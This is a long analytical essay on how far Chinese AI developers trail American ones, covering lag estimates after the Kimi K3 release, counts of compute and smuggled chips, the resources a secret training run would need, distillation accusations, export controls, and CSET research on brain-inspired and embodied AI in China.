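Most of the other estimates were closer to the second figure. The newsletter Interconnects suggested a gap of three to five months, down from an earlier range of six to nine. Dean Ball of OpenAI likened K3's coding to that of the best public models of early 2026, which would put it roughly four to six months behind. thezvi thought the gap was at least four months and probably six. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated about eight months, based only on the quality of K3's pre-training.

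K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. Ethan Mollick, who writes about the uses of AI, called it a very good model that was roughly where he would have expected, "rather than an unexpected leap". Moonshot had improved the design and made K3 much larger than earlier Chinese models, with 2.8 trillion parameters against 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek V4, but it was still a familiar kind of large language model. K3 was therefore a case of catching up, as R1 was, but less surprising to anyone who had followed the trend.

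SemiAnalysis was narrowly right if "truly reach the frontier" means matching the best American models, but its statement gave readers little reason to expect that a Chinese company would soon outscore Opus 4.8. Dylan Patel, the firm's founder, conceded that a very talented small team had made up for much of its shortage of compute, and added that Chinese companies could easily rent chips abroad. Moonshot still ran out of capacity and stopped accepting new subscribers three days after the launch, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. RAND had predicted this kind of trouble in 2025, arguing that a chip shortage would limit how widely China could offer its models more than it would limit the quality of the best one.

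Share prices give a rough idea of how surprised investors were. The day after the announcement, Nvidia fell by about 1%, far less than after R1, and the chipmaker TSMC fell by 7%, although chip shares had already been falling. Fortune (2026) reported that Z.ai, a Chinese competitor of Moonshot, fell by almost 30%, so investors apparently saw K3 as a bigger threat to Z.ai than to most American companies.

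### Why estimates swing with each release

Part of the disagreement comes from timing. Suppose Estmark releases a model every six months, and each one is as good as Norland's best model was four months earlier. Estmark is four months behind on release day. Norland keeps improving while Estmark releases nothing new, so Estmark is ten months behind just before its next release. Its average lag is seven months. Commentators writing on release day will see the gap closing fast, and those writing five months later will see Estmark falling further behind, although neither country has changed its pace.

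People write most about China's models on release days, so public opinion is probably closer to the shorter figure. R1 was an extreme case because it appeared just before several American laboratories released new models.

The difference in ability can also grow even as the lag in months shrinks. scaling01 estimates that the length of the software tasks a model can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model six months behind can handle tasks only about a third as long as the leader can. If the doubling took eight months, a model eight months behind could handle tasks half as long as the leader can. thezvi makes the same point about K3, saying that China was fewer months behind than before but "the months are denser now".

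### Reports from late 2026

By November the mood had turned pessimistic. Z.ai missed its target of releasing its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a person familiar with the matter partly blamed American companies' improved defences against distillation. The same person thought the new American rule on renting chips abroad could delay the model until early 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas computing. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* gave an even bleaker assessment of Chinese developers' prospects, and Ahmed raised the possibility of a nine-month lag.

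If Estmark released a model only once a year, its average lag would rise from seven months to ten, even if each new model were still four months behind on release day. China has many developers whose releases overlap, so the effect on the country as a whole should be smaller. The reports also rely on anonymous sources and describe possible delays. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a smaller model with 750 billion parameters, and claimed that a new design made it perform like a model with two to three trillion. If that is true, the company has already partly worked around its shortage.

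These reports make past lags a weaker guide to future ones. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese developers can do with their own chips, talent and data from what they gain through smuggled chips, distillation and other American inputs. Forecasting the lag therefore partly means forecasting American policy and how well it works.

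Predicting which company will cause the next surprise is harder still. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, points out that dozens of Chinese companies now build competitive models, including the food-delivery company Meituan. He thinks this is one reason even experienced China watchers are often caught off guard. In January 2025, an analyst who had correctly judged China's overall progress could still have been watching the wrong company.

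### How the forecasts did

| Forecast | Claim | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Allison and colleagues, December 2021 | China is a full-spectrum peer in AI | Too high for general models |
| Wang, February 2024 | China has caught up but will not surpass the US | First part too high, second part right so far |
| RAND, May 2025 | Chinese models match American ones in 2025 | Too high on overall measures, nearly right on users' votes |
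| Recorded Future, May 2025 | No sustained Chinese lead by 2030 | Open |
| U.S. Intelligence Community, March 2026 | China aims to lead by 2030 | No forecast of success to check |
| SemiAnalysis, July 2026 | Chinese laboratories cannot truly reach the frontier | Narrowly right about K3, but K3 came closer than the wording suggested |
| Fedasiuk, July 2026 | The lag is a matter of weeks | Too high on broad measures |

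In the table, "too high" means that the forecaster overestimated China. All four forecasters who claimed or predicted rough equality overestimated China, at least on broad measures of ability. Underestimates were mostly about the next release. Before both R1 and K3, many people expected less from China than it soon delivered. As with the famous historical cases, we can't tell from these well-known forecasts how often experts in general are wrong.

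Many of the people who commented on K3 had something to gain. Moonshot was preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) describes how David Sacks, an AI investor and White House adviser, used the model to argue against regulating American developers. Anthropic, a Moonshot competitor, was calling for tighter export controls, arguing that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through distillation (Seth, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, 2026). Sacks and Anthropic wanted different policies, but both had reason to stress how close China was. Ball's praise for K3 deserves a little more weight, because his employer, OpenAI, loses customers to cheap open models.

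The forecasts by scaling01 are the easiest to check because they include an index, a target score and dates. Based on each company's own trend, scaling01 projected that Moonshot would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview on 23 December 2026 and that Z.ai would do so on 31 December, with ranges of several months around each date. Z.ai's delays make its date look doubtful.

Nearly all of these forecasts concern the kind of general model that testers already measure. Moore, the exception, claimed that China was ahead in areas that attracted less attention. If he was right, his warning was the most important of the group, but nobody outside his circle could check it or act on it because he did not name the areas publicly.

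## Chips, efficiency and copying: what a rival has to work with

By outside estimates, the United States has about eight or nine times as much AI compute as China. Lin Junyang of Alibaba suggested that American laboratories have ten to 100 times as much as Chinese ones. If these estimates are roughly right, China's shortage of compute limits what it could train in secret, at least by familiar methods.

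### How analysts count another country's chips

Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. They divide the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the number for Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. On this measure, two of Huawei's newest Ascend chips equal one H100. The unit leaves out memory and software, which can matter a lot. The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with the export controls, counts as only 0.15 of an H100, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls it arguably better than an H100 at running finished models.

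Legal sales are the easiest part to count, because the sellers are public companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* draws on their earnings reports, analysts' estimates and press coverage. Customs records also help, because nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*).

Estimating smuggling takes much more guesswork. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods. On the export side, Epoch AI added up the chips mentioned in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. In the largest case, prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI then guessed that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, partly because investigators catch roughly that share of tax evasion, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. On the Chinese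 side, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers by the amount each might sell. The two methods gave 530,000 and 700,000, and the combined estimate was 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Trade statistics give a cruder check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*.

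Satellite pictures show where some of the chips are. One site is Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* counts a building as running once there are signs such as spinning cooling fans, water vapour above the towers or cars parked in front. It uses the cooling equipment to estimate the site's power, at 170 megawatts in August 2026. From that figure and the likely type of chip, it estimates that the site holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

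Pictures cannot show who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a larger site in the same region, with about 108,000 H100-equivalents that ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses. Analysts also do not know of every site. The public dataset described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered only 10–20% of world capacity, and Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese part of such data as a lower bound.

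ChinaTalk combined most of these methods into a total for China:

| Source of China's compute | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented in other countries | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

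The first three rows add up to about 1.8 million inside China. ChinaTalk is confident in the total only to within a factor of ten. In a second ChinaTalk article, a colleague instead estimated how much compute Chinese developers need to train and run their models, and also reached 2.8 million. The colleague admitted to a lot of guessing, so the match is only mildly reassuring. A reader then pointed to a Chinese government speech giving the country's AI compute as 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does at about one petaflop, it equals about 1.6 million H100s.

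According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72% in the United States. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk uses as a world total, that would be 2 million and 14 million. Cloud companies with American headquarters own about 16 million, because some of their data centres are abroad. The American total is also less sensitive to smuggling. Even if smuggling was at the top of Epoch AI's range and all the smuggled chips came out of the 14 million, the total would fall by only about a ninth.

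These totals are for roughly the end of 2025 and are already out of date. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of the year.

### What a secret training run would need

The size of a training run depends on four things:

training compute = chips × operations per second × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it reaches in practice. It is well below 100%, mostly because chips wait for data from one another.

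Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025. Suppose China wanted to train a model in secret with four times as much, or 2 × 10²⁷. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, half its 8-bit speed. If utilisation is 35% and the run lasts 100 days (8.64 million seconds), each chip contributes

10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.02 × 10²¹ operations.

Dividing 2 × 10²⁷ by that gives about 660,000 chips. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so the run would need nearly 1,400 megawatts, eight times as much as Horinger. It would also occupy more than a third of the compute inside China.

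A planner willing to wait could manage with far less:

| Version of the run | H100-equivalents | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days, 16-bit arithmetic | 660,000 | 1,400 MW |
| 200 days, 16-bit arithmetic | 330,000 | 690 MW |
| 200 days, 8-bit arithmetic | 165,000 | 350 MW |

Smuggled Nvidia chips would bring the power down further, since they do more work per watt than Huawei's.

Horinger and the Ulanqab site together have about 189,000 H100-equivalents, enough on paper for the slowest version. Analysts already watch both sites, but from above, a training run looks much like a busy chatbot service. A developer could therefore probably hide the run inside ordinary data centres, though it could not hide the buildings. The run would leave other traces, because customers would lose the use of those chips for more than six months and the developer would need many more chips for experiments beforehand.

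It is less certain that Huawei's chips could handle training. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them and gave up, even though Huawei sent engineers to help. More recently, the food-delivery company Meituan said it had trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* discusses whether that claim is plausible. DeepSeek still seems wary of training on Huawei's chips. It plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia, but only to run models for users, according to TechNode (2026).

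The formula limits a rival much more in a long contest than in a single secret run. If all 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China were somehow used to train one model for 100 days, they could do about 5.5 × 10²⁷ operations. The American stock could do about 4.2 × 10²⁸ in the same time. China might therefore surprise everyone once with a very large model of a familiar kind, but American developers could respond with a larger one.

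To use that whole advantage, however, American companies would have to pool their chips with competitors. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that the amount of compute in a single project is what matters. When it was written, Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%, but a national project that took over most of China's chips could have had about as much as OpenAI. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at nine to one and considers the same objection, that China might pool its compute when the United States could not. The objection seems serious, since Epoch AI estimates that China's smuggled chips alone roughly equalled all the compute that xAI, the maker of Grok 4, had at the end of 2025.

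Rented chips are the biggest gap in estimates of China's computing power. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is nearly all the capacity that American laboratories were not renting themselves, so it is more a maximum than a likely amount. If China were renting close to that much, the American advantage would be much smaller than eight to one. But a secret programme that depended on rented chips would run on someone else's machines, often an American company's, and Washington could order the owner to cut it off.

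### Efficiency

The compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls over time, although all of the above assumes it stays the same. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. On one test of PhD-level science, the cost of scoring 75% fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

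If the compute needed for training fell at the same 13-fold rate, the 100-day run would need only about 51,000 H100-equivalents and 107 megawatts after one year. It would fit easily inside Horinger, and counting chips would no longer help much in ruling it out.

But that rate is probably too fast, because Epoch AI measured the cost of running models, not of training them. A developer can cut running costs by training a small model to imitate a big one, without making the big one cheaper to train. The rate also depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about threefold a year on one set of competition mathematics problems to 1,000-fold at some levels of performance. At the threefold rate, the same run would still need about 220,000 H100-equivalents and 460 megawatts after a year.

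Even at the faster rate, China could only build this year's model with much less compute next year, and by then American developers would have moved on. American developers can also apply any published saving to eight times as much compute, so Chinese developers would need methods eight times as efficient and would have to keep them secret. At a 13-fold annual rate, an eightfold advantage is worth about ten months of progress (log 8 ÷ log 13 ≈ 0.8 years). At a threefold rate, it is worth almost two years. A secret head start of ten months is easy to imagine, but one of two years is harder to imagine, especially for companies that publish most of their methods.

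Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that even this understates the problem for China. Finding better algorithms takes experiments that need compute, so the side with more chips should also find more of the efficiency gains. In Anthropic's view, algorithmic progress multiplies compute and can't replace it. This argument is convincing for the many small improvements that engineers find by trying hundreds of variants, but less so for an idea that a few people could test on a small model. An unexpected leap would more likely come from an idea of that sort.

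### Surprises in chipmaking

China could also have more or better chips than anyone realises. Its chips have surprised people before. On 29 August 2023, while the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China, Huawei began selling a new phone, the Mate 60 Pro, with almost no publicity. The research firm TechInsights took one apart and found a processor that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, had made with a 7-nanometre process. (The number is a trade label for a generation of chipmaking, and smaller numbers are newer.) American officials had designed the export controls to hold Chinese manufacturers at about 14 nanometres.

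The most advanced chips need extreme-ultraviolet lithography (EUV), which prints patterns with light of a very short wavelength. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells EUV machines, and the Dutch government never let it ship one to China. SMIC made its chip with the previous generation of equipment, printing each fine layer in several passes, which is slower and ruins more chips. Specialists had some warning, because TechInsights had found a simpler 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine the year before. The bigger surprise was that SMIC could make a complicated processor in large enough numbers to sell in a phone.

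The reported EUV programme is a better example of a hidden effort. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had finished a prototype EUV machine early that year. Some recruits worked under false names. The prototype filled most of a factory floor and generated extreme ultraviolet light, but it had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. In April 2025, ASML's chief executive had said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. He may still be right, because ASML took almost two decades to get from its first prototype to chips that customers could buy.

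In both surprises, Chinese engineers were following a path that others had already taken, so neither was a leapfrog. A working EUV machine would not close the gap in compute on its own. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC's capacity would soon stop limiting Huawei. The shortage is now in high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million foreign-made stacks before the United States restricted them in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that supply to run out in 2026.

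Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 output at 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, or less than 4% of Nvidia's output. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei could make around 1% as much as Nvidia in 2028. Epoch AI also tested assumptions more generous to Huawei. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as its Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028, it would reach about 11% of Nvidia's output that year. If Chinese memory production grew 18-fold by the end of 2030, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

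To overturn these figures, China would have to hide new memory factories, new lithography machines and the finished chips. It might hide one of these for a while, but a hidden supply big enough to match the American stock is very implausible, at least before 2030. After that, the forecasts are much less reliable, and China may also find it easier to power its data centres.

### Distillation

American companies have accused Chinese ones of distilling their models, or training on the models' answers, on a huge scale and against their terms of service. OpenAI told a congressional committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models. That same month, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million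 to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek. US officials have made similar accusations.

China's foreign ministry has called the accusations groundless. DeepSeek had responded to an earlier version of them in September 2025, in material published with its *Nature* article about R1. It said it had not deliberately trained the underlying model on OpenAI's outputs, but that web pages in its training data contained some of them. This is plausible, since the web contains a lot of text from ChatGPT, but the explanation does not cover Anthropic's later charge about fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's figures come from its own logs, which outsiders cannot check, and it has an interest in tighter controls on its competitors. Still, the figures are specific, and it would be odd if companies short of chips had ignored a cheap source of training data.

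The 16 million exchanges could not have replaced pre-training. If each contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion, less than a thousandth of the 36 trillion tokens on which Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max. But they could have been very useful in the later stages of training, where a few million good examples of how to plan a task or use a tool can greatly change a model's behaviour. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges look too few to explain much of its success.

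Distillation explains catching up better than overtaking, because it works only while there is a stronger model to copy. The copier can't start until it has access to that model, so there is always some delay. A distilled model can sometimes beat its source, for instance if the developer combines answers from several models and then trains further on problems with checkable solutions, as DeepSeek did with R1. But the extra ability then comes from the further training, which takes additional compute.

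If distillation has been helping Chinese developers keep up, the lag should grow as American companies get better at blocking it. Z.ai's delays in November may be an early sign, although its trouble renting chips could explain them just as well.

### Whether export controls slow China or redirect it

People who want to keep or tighten the controls argue that compute is what Chinese developers lack most. Anthropic points out that Chinese executives say so themselves, and thinks that tighter controls and a crackdown on distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, estimates that if the United States sold China three million H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so the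 sale would add more compute than ChinaTalk estimates China has in total, including rented chips.

Their opponents reply that expensive chips push Chinese developers towards methods that Americans would not bother to try. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such a shift by counting how often programmers copied public language-model projects to work on them. Around major American policy announcements, weekly copies rose by 0.143 per Chinese project and 0.012 per American one. After the October 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also gave relatively more attention to compressing models, running them cheaply and adapting them with little compute. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reports that hardware designers have adjusted as well, moving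 towards custom chips that are cheaper to make in Chinese factories.

Jin and colleagues claim only that these are associations. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 controls, and Chinese researchers would have rushed into language models even without the controls. US researchers also work on the methods they turned to, since every large American developer wants cheaper models. So the study supports the claim that controls changed what Chinese researchers work on, but gives little reason to think they are now exploring something the Americans have missed.

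Even without export controls, China would have less compute than the United States because its companies have less money. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Chan gives scarce capital and scarce compute as two of the reasons for China's interest in efficiency and physical AI.

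Both sides could be right. Controls could delay China by several months on the familiar approach and slightly raise the chance that it finds a different one. A government worried about an unnoticed leap would find that trade-off uncomfortable, because it can measure the delay but not the added chance.

Two US policy moves could help show whether compute is what holds China back. The United States eased controls on H200 sales in January 2026 and moved to restrict overseas chip rental in November. If compute is the constraint, China's lag should shrink after a large delivery of H200s and grow after its developers lose rented chips. It will be hard to separate these effects from those of changes in distillation over the same period.

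A second test would compare the training compute of Chinese and American models of equal ability released in the same month. Scarcity would seem to be producing better methods if the Chinese models took less and less compute relative to the American ones, but not if both sides improved at the same rate. The comparison needs accurate figures for training compute, including the compute behind any model that the developer distilled.

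Developers elsewhere could serve as a control group. Laboratories in France or South Korea can buy any chip, but they can't afford nearly as many as Google. If they have turned towards efficiency as sharply as Chinese laboratories, the cause is probably a shortage of money, and lifting the controls would do little to change the direction of Chinese research. The strongest evidence for the redirection theory would be a Chinese method that worked with far fewer chips and that American engineers still could not reproduce a year after learning of it.

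## Research papers, patents and state plans: approaches few outsiders measure

A Chinese method that needed few chips would barely change estimates of compute, and the usual tests would not detect one that produced a clever robot instead of a chatbot. Evidence of either might still appear in print, because Chinese scientists publish papers and officials publish plans. A small team at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has studied these publications for years. Its lead analyst, William Hannas, used to be the CIA's senior expert on openly available Chinese sources.

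Hannas, Chang and colleagues argue that American companies have bet nearly everything on large language models, while China also backs other routes to general AI. Their 2022 study, *China's Advanced AI Research*, divided Chinese work into three kinds: mainstream machine learning, brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces. Their later studies give more weight to embodied AI.

### How the alternatives are meant to work

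Much brain-inspired AI uses spiking neural networks. In an ordinary network, each unit passes on a number every time the network runs. A spiking unit adds up incoming pulses, loses part of the total at every step, and sends out a pulse only when the total reaches a threshold:

V(t) = λV(t − 1) + incoming pulses × their weights

Suppose λ is 0.5, the threshold is 1 and each incoming pulse adds 0.6. Three pulses in a row bring the total to 0.6, then 0.9, then 1.05, so the unit fires. Pulses at every second step never bring it above 0.8, so the unit doesn't fire. It therefore responds to timing, and a chip designed for such units can save power by doing nothing when no pulse arrives. In 2020 researchers in Zhejiang built the Darwin Mouse, a computer with 792 of these chips. It can emulate about 120 million neurons, roughly as many as a mouse has, on 350 to 500 watts, though that doesn't mean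 it can do what a mouse does.

Some Chinese scientists also want to train networks differently. The standard procedure calculates how much every weight in the network contributed to an error, which takes a great deal of computation. Under a rule borrowed from the brain, a connection grows stronger if its pulse arrives just before the receiving unit fires and weaker if it arrives just after, so each connection needs only local information. Supporters hope that such rules will require less computation and let a network learn a new task without forgetting an old one.

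Embodied AI depends on a feedback loop, which the head of Z.ai describes in an interview quoted in Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. Suppose a robot reaches for a cup. Its world model, the part that forecasts how the surroundings will respond to an action, predicts that the cup will rise, but the cup slips. The training program compares the prediction with the outcome, adjusts the model and can send the improvement to other robots. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, argues that a model trained on fixed data can learn only what people have already expressed, whereas the physical world keeps providing new information.

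It supplies them slowly, though, because a robot can't drop a cup faster than gravity allows. The Shanghai company AgiBot runs a data factory with just over 100 human-operated robots. If each works ten hours a day, they gather about 1,000 hours of experience daily. A fleet of 10,000 would gather 100,000 hours a day, which is one reason a country that makes and uses many robots might have an advantage.

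Brain-computer interfaces use electrodes on the scalp or inside the skull to pick up electrical activity, and a program learns which patterns go with which intentions. One laboratory at Tsinghua University works with targets that flicker at different rates. The visual part of the brain pulses at the rate of the target a person is watching, so the computer can tell which one they have chosen. This could help a paralysed patient type, but it doesn't make anyone cleverer. NeuraMatrix, a company that grew out of Tsinghua, openly aims to enhance healthy people by merging human and artificial intelligence. That would probably require the machine to send useful information into the brain as well as read signals from it.

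Each approach needs its own test. A brain-inspired system would rival language models if it matched one on held-out questions after training with, say, a tenth of the compute, and kept that advantage as both grew larger. For embodied AI, researchers could take two copies of a model, give only one experience from robots, and see whether that copy got better at unfamiliar tasks and at written problems about planning or physics. A human-AI hybrid would have to outperform the same person using the same AI through a keyboard. None of CSET's four main studies reports a result like these.

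### The first search, and what it missed

For the 2022 study, Hannas and colleagues began with organisations they found on Chinese websites, chosen for their standing, publications and declared aims. They added speakers at AGI conferences since 2009, staff of brain-inspired AI institutes, and authors whose journal papers matched certain keywords. They produced descriptions of about 30 organisations and a prototype database for monitoring them.

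The list was a poor guide to which companies would matter. Of today's leading Chinese developers, it included Alibaba but not Z.ai or MiniMax, and DeepSeek and Moonshot did not exist yet.

Xiamen University ran an "artificial brain" project until 2011, and a 2017 survey of the world's AGI projects dropped it. When Hannas and colleagues searched again in 2021, they found a revived AI institute, professors who wrote about AGI, and 93 papers co-written with the technology company Tencent. They concluded that the university was probably returning to AGI research, though they admitted they had not found a "hot" programme and that joint papers show only who works with whom.

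The team overlooked Wuhan, an inland city it had not thought of as an AI centre. One school at Wuhan University had published 1,249 AI papers in Chinese journals in 2020, the second-highest total in the country. A brain-mapping scientist in the city had received a state grant of $10.2 million, about 87 times the average for projects linking AI and the brain in 2018. The team had seen the grant but set it aside as an outlier. It also missed the opening of a large AI computing centre there in May 2021. Like the American analysts who knew about the calcium from Bitterfeld, the team had some of the evidence before it understood it. The team added that it might have overlooked another "transformative development happening in a provincial lab".

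A high paper count is weak evidence of such a development. CSET's *China’s Cognitive AI Research*, a later study of papers from 2018 to 2022, found that most were about routine applications. It also found a significant body of work on technologies that could lead to AGI. This suggests that some Chinese researchers were serious about AGI, but not that they were close to achieving it.

### Chinese doubts about language models

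In *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (January 2025), Hannas, Chang and colleagues examined whether the weaknesses of these models were pushing Chinese scientists towards other approaches. They collected public statements by about ten prominent scientists, read national and local government plans, and searched for papers from 2021 onwards, mainly by Chinese authors, that mentioned both AGI and language models. Of the 78 papers they found, the lead analyst rejected 15 as off topic, and a subject expert reviewed the other 63 and picked out 24 as examples.

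The most outspoken critic was Zhu Songchun, who left the University of California, Los Angeles, to found the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. He compared China's progress on language models to climbing Everest when the goal is to reach the Moon. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, believes that only a system modelled on the brain's structure and evolution will work. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, is less critical. He thinks there is still much to gain from bigger models, but that human-level AI will also need experience of the world. In an earlier CSET survey, 74% of the Chinese AI researchers who responded expected brain-inspired AI to lead to AGI. The figure was 83% among specialists in brain-inspired AI, but people who expect an approach to succeed are more likely to specialise in it.

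These statements show that eminent Chinese scientists have doubts about language models. They are weaker evidence about what most researchers do. The reviewer chose the 24 papers as examples, so they can't show what share of Chinese research goes to alternatives. Judging by their titles, most test, adapt or improve language models rather than replace them. Tang and Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, co-wrote one of the papers, and their companies went on to build some of China's best language models.

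Part of the criticism also became outdated quickly. Zhu said that large models lacked mathematical reasoning, and Hannas and colleagues agreed that the models had no proper mechanism for reasoning at all. By spring 2026, CAISI's mathematics tests were too easy to show a difference between the leading Chinese and American models. Zhu's complaint that people cannot interpret what happens inside the models is less outdated.

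Hannas and colleagues compare China's support for other routes to AI with its early decision to lead in solar panels. China now makes at least 75% of the world's supply, but solar panels already worked when it made that decision. It improved them and made them more cheaply, in enormous numbers. A government can fund a search for a new kind of AI in the same way, but it can't be nearly as confident that there is something to find.

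### Wuhan, as built and as planned

*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) examines the city the team had earlier missed, using local newspapers, government notices, institute websites, developers' speeches and a state funding guide. It describes two projects. In one, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Huawei supply AI to the city's industries. In the other, Zhu's group and Peking University are building a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society in which officials could try out policies.

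The developers see both as ways to educate an AI. It would learn from the activity of a whole city instead of a fixed collection of text, improve the services it provides, and learn from the results. Zhu also wants to build values into the system from the start, which the authors think would appeal to a Communist Party worried about what language models might say.

| | In place, according to Chinese sources | Planned or projected |
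|---|---|---|
| Computing | AI centre with 400 petaflops (September 2024) | 30,000 petaflops across the city in 2025 |
| Models | Zidong Taichu 3.0, with a claimed 100 billion parameters | A platform for "controllable" AGI |
| Social simulator | Version 1.0 (October 2024) | A tool for governing very large cities |
| Reach | About 300 companies using the AI centre | Hubei province, then the whole country |

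The computing centre is small by current standards. If its capacity figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it has the power of about 400 H100s. Huawei's site at Horinger has about 200 times as much. Even the city's projected total would be well under half of Horinger's. Wuhan is therefore an unlikely place for a giant conventional training run, although a method that learned efficiently from experience might not need one.

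The simulator is harder to judge. One of its developers said in March 2025 that it builds a virtual society of millions of people and predicts the long-term effects of policies. Hannas and colleagues quote many such descriptions but cite no test of the predictions and no evidence that an AI inside the simulator has picked up any general skill. A program could forecast crowd behaviour well without being able to do anything else. Hannas and colleagues expect the programme to spread if it succeeds, or if officials think it has, because Chinese technology programmes typically begin with a local demonstration.

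### Robots become national policy

By the end of 2025 embodied AI had moved from a few institutes into national plans. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) documents this shift using official announcements since 2023, statements by scientists, a survey of research centres and a count of papers. Beijing's city government listed embodied AI among several "new paths" in May 2023. Premier Li Qiang put it in the national government's annual work report for the first time in March 2025, and the Party's Central Committee made it a priority that October. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 also encourages it, in a sentence that also mentions AGI.

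A centre in Beijing has published a large standardised dataset for training robots, and one in Shanghai has a simulation platform that can train 100 kinds of robot. Beijing's plan for 2025 to 2027 sets targets of about 10,000 robots in use, more than 100 key technologies and an industry worth 100 billion yuan.

The team searched titles and abstracts for five Chinese and English versions of "embodied AI" and counted papers with at least one author at a Chinese institution. The number rose steadily from 2023 and jumped in the second quarter of 2025. Tsinghua came first with 43 papers between January 2022 and September 2025, followed by Peking University with 26. These are small totals for such large universities. The rise may partly reflect a change in wording, since a group that already worked on "intelligent robots" would enter the count as soon as it adopted the new phrase.

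Local governments also have reasons to adopt the phrase, because money and approval go to work that fits national priorities. About ten provinces and cities mentioned embodied intelligence or intelligent robots in their own work reports in 2025. Beijing's Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, founded in November 2023, became an Embodied Intelligent Robot Innovation Center less than a year later. It gained national status at the same time, so more than the name may have changed, but anyone searching for the new phrase might have mistaken it for a new centre.

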